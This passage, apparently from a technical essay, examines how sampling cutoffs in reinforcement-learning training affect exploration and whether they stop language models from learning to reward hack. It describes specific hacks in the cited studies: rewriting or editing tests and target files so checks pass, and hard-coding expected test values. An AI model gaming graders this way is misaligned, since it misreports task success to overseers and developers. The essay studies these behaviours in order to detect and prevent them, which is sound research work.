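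No published study directly compares pruning with calibrated weights. Li, Xu and colleagues used a dense model and Yu and colleagues trained only mixtures of experts, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their results. Still, developers can use calibrated weights to handle numerical disagreement, so that disagreement alone doesn't require them to remove unlikely tokens.

### Removing some of the tail and protecting the rest

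*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) argues against removing too many unlikely tokens. It says exploration declines during training because useful but unlikely tokens, which it calls "reasoning sparks", gradually disappear. Among low-probability tokens, the useful ones had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones. The proposed method therefore filters out tokens it treats as noise and adds a term to the objective that stops the remaining unlikely tokens from disappearing. Training continued for around 3,000 steps, and accuracy was 2.66 percentage points higher than with the baseline methods.

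This result is a better argument for a very low probability threshold than for ordinary top-p, because top-p 0.95 removes useful alternatives along with the noise where the model is confident. But the result is a difference in averages, so a filter that removes much of the noise may also remove some useful tokens that are even less likely.

### A direct test of narrow and wide sampling

Li, Mishra and colleagues, whose entropy-based top-k rule came up earlier, varied the number of tokens the sampler could draw from, whereas the experiments above changed the mask, the weights or the objective. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to write programs, using 1,323 problems that the model had solved in at most two of five attempts before this training. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. All runs sampled 8 responses per problem at temperature 1 without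 top-p.

They compared the models after 150 million sampled tokens, including those in failed and unfinished responses. A wider cutoff can lead to longer responses, and a comparison by training step would hide the extra tokens. One version of the training began with top-k at 10, widened it to 20 at about 50 million tokens and removed the cutoff at about 100 million. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 300 validation problems, with standard deviations over three runs.

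| Tokens available in training | Average accuracy | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 18.3 ± 2.5 | 21.0, 16.0, 18.1 |
| Top 10 | 21.5 ± 2.6 | 23.2, 22.8, 18.5 |
| Top 20 | 23.4 ± 1.3 | 21.9, 23.8, 24.3 |
| Top 10, then top 20, then full | 23.3 ± 2.5 | 25.3, 24.1, 20.5 |

At this budget, the worst run with top-k 20 beat the best run with the full vocabulary, which is the study's clearest evidence that a cutoff can help. The widening schedule did no better than a constant top-k of 20, but it beat a constant top-k of 10 by 2.1, 1.3 and 2.0 points in the three pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair started from the same partly trained model, so these differences are more reliable than the averages.

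Most of the numbers are interpolated because Li, Mishra and colleagues tested the models only every 20 updates, and those tests could be more than 100 million tokens apart. They tested one of the scheduled runs at 51.4 million tokens and next at 153.5 million, with no measurement between the two changes in its cutoff. When they used the nearest actual test for each run instead, the averages barely changed, and the full vocabulary still ranked last at 17.8 percent.

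The advantage of widening largely disappeared in a follow-up. The researchers repeated two of the three pairs from their earlier starting points and reused the third pair's results. The schedule's average gain over a constant top-k of 10 fell from 1.80 to 0.38 points, with a standard deviation of 1.87, so the two new pairs must have averaged a small loss. Going straight from top 10 to the full vocabulary at 100 million tokens gave the highest average, 24.2 percent, but it beat a constant top-k of 10 in only two of three pairs.

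Widening showed no benefit on the held-out test. In a single repeat of the experiment, the models trained with the schedule and with a constant top-k of 10 both solved 23.87 percent of 300 new problems. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −2.80 to +2.87 points. The model trained with the full vocabulary scored 23.07 percent, 0.8 points lower. On the validation problems, that model had scored 24.05 percent, higher than any of the three full-vocabulary runs in the main comparison. Chance differences between runs may therefore account for much of the five-point gap in the table. The repeat didn't include top-k 20, the best constant setting.

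### Why a narrower cutoff might have helped

Li, Mishra and colleagues proposed that, for the same number of tokens, the right cutoff would give more of the mixed groups that GRPO learns from, those with both successes and failures. They counted such groups over the last 50 million tokens of the runs:

| Tokens available in training | Mixed groups | Average response length | Mixed groups per million tokens |
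|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 throughout | 52.3% | 8,152 | 8.13 |
| Top 10, then full | 54.4% | 9,121 | 7.48 |
| Top 10, then top 20, then full | 53.9% | 8,421 | 8.13 |

Wider sampling gave slightly more mixed groups but also longer responses, so the number of mixed groups per million tokens didn't rise. All these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The proposed mechanism therefore doesn't explain why the schedule did better in the main comparison. The table also has no run that used the full vocabulary from the start, so it doesn't show why those runs did worst.

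The cutoff also changed the size of the updates. The trainer used a full softmax and multiplied each token's update by its importance weight, which equals the retained mass Z apart from small differences between the engines. At a position where the top 10 tokens hold 70 percent of the probability, top-k 10 shrinks the update to 0.7 of its size under the full vocabulary. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels a change that affects all updates equally, but a narrow cutoff shrinks updates more at uncertain positions than at confident ones, so uncertain positions have less influence on training.

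The weights also leave most of the drift described in the previous section, which doesn't occur with full sampling. So the runs differ in which tokens the model samples, how strongly it learns at each position and how the probabilities of excluded tokens change. Li, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences in results to exploration alone. Repeating the runs with mask replay would remove the extra scaling and the drift, so the runs would differ mainly in which tokens the model can sample.

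### Efficiency and what a model can still learn

A budget of 150 million tokens is also very small for learning from rare events. At about 8,000 tokens per response, it covers roughly 18,000 responses, or 36 rounds of sampling. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 responses would appear 0.2 times on average. With full sampling, poor unlikely tokens would therefore do harm from the first round, while the model would rarely have time to find and reinforce a useful one. The schedule reduces this harm, but it samples from the full vocabulary for only the last third of the run.

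Li, Mishra and colleagues measured average accuracy over five attempts at each problem, which doesn't distinguish new solutions from greater reliability on familiar problems. They tested every model at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. These cutoffs would also hide any solution that training had made more common but that still depended on a token they exclude.

For this model and task, then, a moderate cutoff probably made better use of a small sampling budget. The study can't show which behaviors the cutoff kept the model from learning. To find out, researchers could reward only a behavior that the model already produces at a known, very low rate, and train long enough that sampling without a cutoff should produce it many times. Matched runs with a cutoff would then show whether the model learns the behavior by another route or never learns it.

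## Can a cutoff keep a model from learning to hack or seek reward?

A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task, for example by rewriting the tests that check a program. A cutoff can keep training from directly reinforcing a hack if every way of carrying it out needs a token that the cutoff excludes. It doesn't stop a hack that the model can write with likely tokens, and it also keeps training from penalizing whatever it excludes.

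### The case for a cutoff

In GRPO, the reward affects the model only through the advantage. A success strengthens whatever computations in the network helped to produce it. The update contains no description of the reward or of other ways to earn it, so a model doesn't start to aim at reward just because a trainer computes one. Training strengthens reasoning about what the grader will accept only if that reasoning occurs, affects the output and leads to a reward.

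Suppose a coding model has just seen a test fail. Token A starts a fix to the program, B starts another look at the tests, and C starts an edit that makes the tests always pass. If their probabilities are again 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, top-p 0.95 at T = 1 keeps C out of every rollout at this position. The edit would earn full reward, but training can't reinforce it here because it is never sampled.

Blocking the first few samples of a hack could matter a lot, because GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. If one rollout in a group of 16 hacks the tests and the other 15 fail, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage is only +0.88. GRPO therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve.

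Top-p sampling kept isolated foreign words out of Microsoft AI's rollouts, but it may not keep out a hack, because a hack can consist entirely of likely tokens.

### Tokens and motives

Reward hacking is different from reward seeking. A model that hard-codes the expected values for three known tests is reward hacking, but it may have no aim beyond finishing the task. A reward seeker would choose reward even if that meant leaving the task undone.

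*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes a dispute about how easily training produces a model that seeks reward. One view is that reward becomes a model's target only under narrow conditions, which may not hold for more powerful future systems. The writer gwern disagrees and considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

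A cutoff excludes tokens based on their probabilities, regardless of the reasoning they belong to. Language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning starts, so reasoning about reward may not be rare. A sentence such as "The tests only check three inputs, so I can return those values" contains no unusual words, and each token may be the most likely one given the words before it. "Let me look at the tests" can begin either honest debugging or a search for a loophole.

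A motive also doesn't have to appear in the text. The network runs its internal computations before the sampler draws each token. If a computation that predicts the grader's response helps make an ordinary token A likely, then rewarding A can strengthen that computation. The cutoff sets an exact limit on which tokens can be reinforced in a given context, but that limit doesn't apply to the computations that produce them.

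### Hacks that likely tokens can reach

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or cheat. The model can edit both the file with the numbers and target and the file with the code that checks its answer. Training rewards any output that passes the check. A separate calculation, hidden from the model, determines whether it solved the original puzzle.

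Eight instruction-tuned models went straight into GRPO training. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, ended up hacking about 60 percent of the time, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

That hack resembles the deliberately miscopied digit discussed earlier, so whether top-p 0.95 would have blocked it depends on how certain the untrained model was of the correct digits. Researchers could measure that certainty before training.

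A cutoff can even favor a hack. Suppose a hard problem has an honest solution that starts with a token of probability 0.02, outside the nucleus, and a hack that starts with a token of probability 0.10, inside it. With full sampling, training can reinforce both, but with the cutoff, the hack is the only rewarded solution the model can sample, so training reinforces only the hack.

### How training text and prompts make a hack more likely

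Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 such answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 answers that passed the check. Successful hacks passed too, and they made up about 1.2 percent of the kept answers, or roughly 190.

This small share of hacks led some models that hadn't hacked before to learn hacking during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never hacked after fine-tuning, but their hacking rates rose within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and peaked at 80 to 90 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate stayed near zero despite the same fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed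 near zero throughout, and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

Whether top-p 0.95 would have blocked the seeded hack depends on how the hacks were spread across puzzles. Suppose the decision to hack comes down to one token, and fine-tuning teaches the model to choose it as often as the examples did, 1.2 percent of the time. If that rate were the same on every puzzle, the honest token would have a probability of 0.988, and top-p 0.95 would keep only that token. Without a cutoff, about 18 percent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a hack. But o4-mini cheated when it was stuck, so the hacks were probably concentrated on hard puzzles. If they all fell on the hardest tenth, the hack's probability there would be about 12 percent, and top-p 0.95 would keep it.

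In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Models trained on higher shares began hacking earlier. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19 percent with the 5 percent share, and it reached around half with the larger shares. In the one-token calculation, top-p 0.95 keeps the hack out of the nucleus only if its share is 5 percent or less.

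Microsoft AI did not deliberately include text generated by language models in its pretraining data, and it tried to remove any that was in the data it collected. This avoided one source of such examples, but human-written code and discussions of cheating could still teach a model how to hack.

A prompt can also make an unlikely opening more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. The experiment tested harmful answers, not reward hacks, but it shows that a behavior excluded under one prompt can be common under another.

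Learning one hack can also make others more likely. After training on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41 percent of its solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 4 percent before any of this training. The fine-tuned models had learned to override the checker on the puzzles, but on HumanEval the model cheated by writing the expected test results into the program. So a cutoff may stop blocking a hack if training rewards a similar one elsewhere, because that training can raise the blocked hack's probability through the shared parameters until it enters the nucleus.

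### Related experiments

A limited search found no published experiment that varied temperature or top-p during training and measured how often the model learned to hack. *T1* (2025) varied the training temperature but reported its effects on stability and performance, not on hacking. Training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps, while 1.2 worked better. Adding min-p made collapse more likely, so the final recipe combined a high temperature with top-p.

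*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports what it calls severe reward hacking under GRPO. Test accuracy fell from about 75 percent to 58.4 percent at step 240, while training accuracy stayed high. The paper attributes the gap to the model fitting the rewards seen in training samples without generalizing to the decoding used in tests. Ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern, so these scores don't show that the model exploited a flaw in the grader.

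*SimHack* (2026) uses a few earlier training runs to predict when hacking will start. It says such predictions could inform rollout settings, among other choices, but the interventions it reports as successful changed the order or selection of training problems. Reinforcement learning runs confirmed that these changes delayed hacking.

Countdown-Code would suit a direct test. Researchers could start from the model fine-tuned on data with 1.2 percent hacks, train separate copies with top-p at 0.90, 0.95 and 1, and then test each copy without a cutoff. Mask replay in the truncated runs would keep the drift described earlier from distorting the result.

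### What training never samples, it never penalizes

A cutoff that keeps training from reinforcing a hack also keeps training from penalizing it. Suppose the grader detects C, the edit to the tests, and gives it a reward of 0, while A and B both get 1. With full sampling, a group of 64 rollouts contains C about 86 percent of the time. If C appears once, its advantage is −7.94, so its probability falls quickly at first, then more slowly as C is sampled less often. Top-p 0.95 excludes C, so every rollout gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0. C keeps its probability of 3 percent in the full softmax, unless updates from other contexts change it.

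Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trainer subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever it detected a hack. As the penalty increased, the model's cheating rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on another set of programming problems. A trainer can apply such penalties only to hacks that appear in rollouts.

Sampling the hack isn't always enough to correct it, either. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earns 0.25, more than a failed answer. If it is the only rollout in a group of 16 to earn anything, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives it an advantage of +3.87, the same as with no penalty. At least four of the other rollouts must solve the problem honestly before the hack's advantage turns negative. Full sampling therefore lets training correct a hack, but with a weak penalty it can also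 help the hack spread on hard problems.

A cutoff also makes rollouts less informative. Developers often look for hacks in rollouts, change the training to prevent them, and then look for new ones. If the sampler can't draw C, the rollouts will contain no such edit at this position, no matter how likely the model is to make one without the cutoff.

### When users sample more widely

The settings used after release determine whether this untested behavior appears. Suppose a developer trains with top-p 0.95 and a user then runs the model at T = 1 without a cutoff. An agent that meets the same three-token choice 20 times in a task would start an edit to the tests at least once in about 46 percent of tasks, though it would never have done so during training. The user would also see what the model does after C, which no training rollout had included.

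NVIDIA's recommended settings for running *DeepSeek-V3.2* locally, temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, would exclude C here, but someone who runs the weights locally can choose other settings. Even with top-p at 0.95, C enters the nucleus at T = 1.25 if the software applies temperature before top-p.

Recommended settings can also allow more tokens than the training settings did. DeepSeek hasn't listed the top-p value it used for the rollouts. If it was 0.90, the training sampler would have kept only A in this example, while a user sampling at 0.95 could also get B, which training had never tested there.

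In the reverse case, the developer trains without a cutoff and the user applies top-p 0.95. The user's cutoff removes C if training has lowered its probability from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, but keeps it if training has rewarded C and raised it to 60 percent. The table compares the combinations, assuming that nothing else changes C's probability.

| Training sampler | User's sampler | If training would penalize C | If training would reward C |
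|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | Full support | C becomes rare | C becomes common |
| Full support | Top-p 0.95 | C disappears once it is rare enough | C stays common |
| Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.95 | C doesn't appear | C doesn't appear |
| Top-p 0.95 | Full support | C appears 3 percent of the time | C appears 3 percent of the time |

Khalifa and colleagues' results confirm that narrow sampling after training doesn't remove a hack that training has made common. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3 percent of cases when it always took the most likely token and in 85.0 percent at temperature 1. The 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack without fine-tuning hacked in 60.7 and 60.0 percent of cases, respectively.

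### Estimating rare behavior before release

A developer who trains with a cutoff can sample the finished model without one to look for behavior that training missed, but finding rare behavior takes many samples. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 answers, a test with 10,000 answers has a 9.5 percent chance of showing it, while a million answers to users would contain about ten cases. Testing with the training cutoff on would miss the behavior if the cutoff excludes every token sequence that produces it.

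Angell and colleagues show that testing a model with one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always taking the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

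This comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wider sampling. It also relies on an automated judge to identify harmful answers. If the judge flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would be wrongly counted as producing a harmful answer.

They use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can. Sampling it with top-p would remove some of those answers, so the estimate could miss the ones that a training cutoff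 had excluded.

One variant takes only the first few tokens from the unsafe version and lets the original model finish the answer. Developers could use this approach to see how a model continues an opening that its training sampler excluded.

It is hard to find an unsafe version that misbehaves in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if this substitute gives too little probability to some of the original's failures, a few samples get enormous weights and can make the estimate unreliable. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about Qwen 3 4B, raises a similar problem. If the original model's rare insults use one word and the substitute's usually use another, increasing the substitute's influence reveals little about the original's choice. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation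 in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the failure.

Some forecasts extend a small test to a much larger number of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

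1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

If every query has a 0.00001 probability of producing the behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1 percent over 1,000 queries and 63 percent over 100,000. Real queries differ widely in this probability, so much of the risk comes from the few with the highest values. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They extend the line to predict the highest scores among many more queries. When they used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

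The forecast applies only to the sampling settings used to measure the probabilities. If a cutoff blocks every harmful answer to a query, the query's elicitation probability is zero and its score is minus infinity, so the query can't help predict what the model would do without a cutoff. A developer would need to repeat the measurement with the widest settings that users can choose.

Top-p, top-k and min-p cutoffs always keep the most likely token, so they can't block a harmful token when an input makes it the most likely one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the most likely one, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their small models always output the most likely token, so the only randomness comes from the input.

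Wu and Hilton checked their estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs, but limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. Searching for inputs that trigger the token generally worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both beat random sampling.

For the rarest tokens, though, the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*). Parulekar and Liu instead break a very rare event into a series of more common steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Their method was more accurate than the best earlier activation method for two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.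 A developer checking for dangerous behavior may prefer overestimates, since an estimate of zero could simply mean that the search failed.
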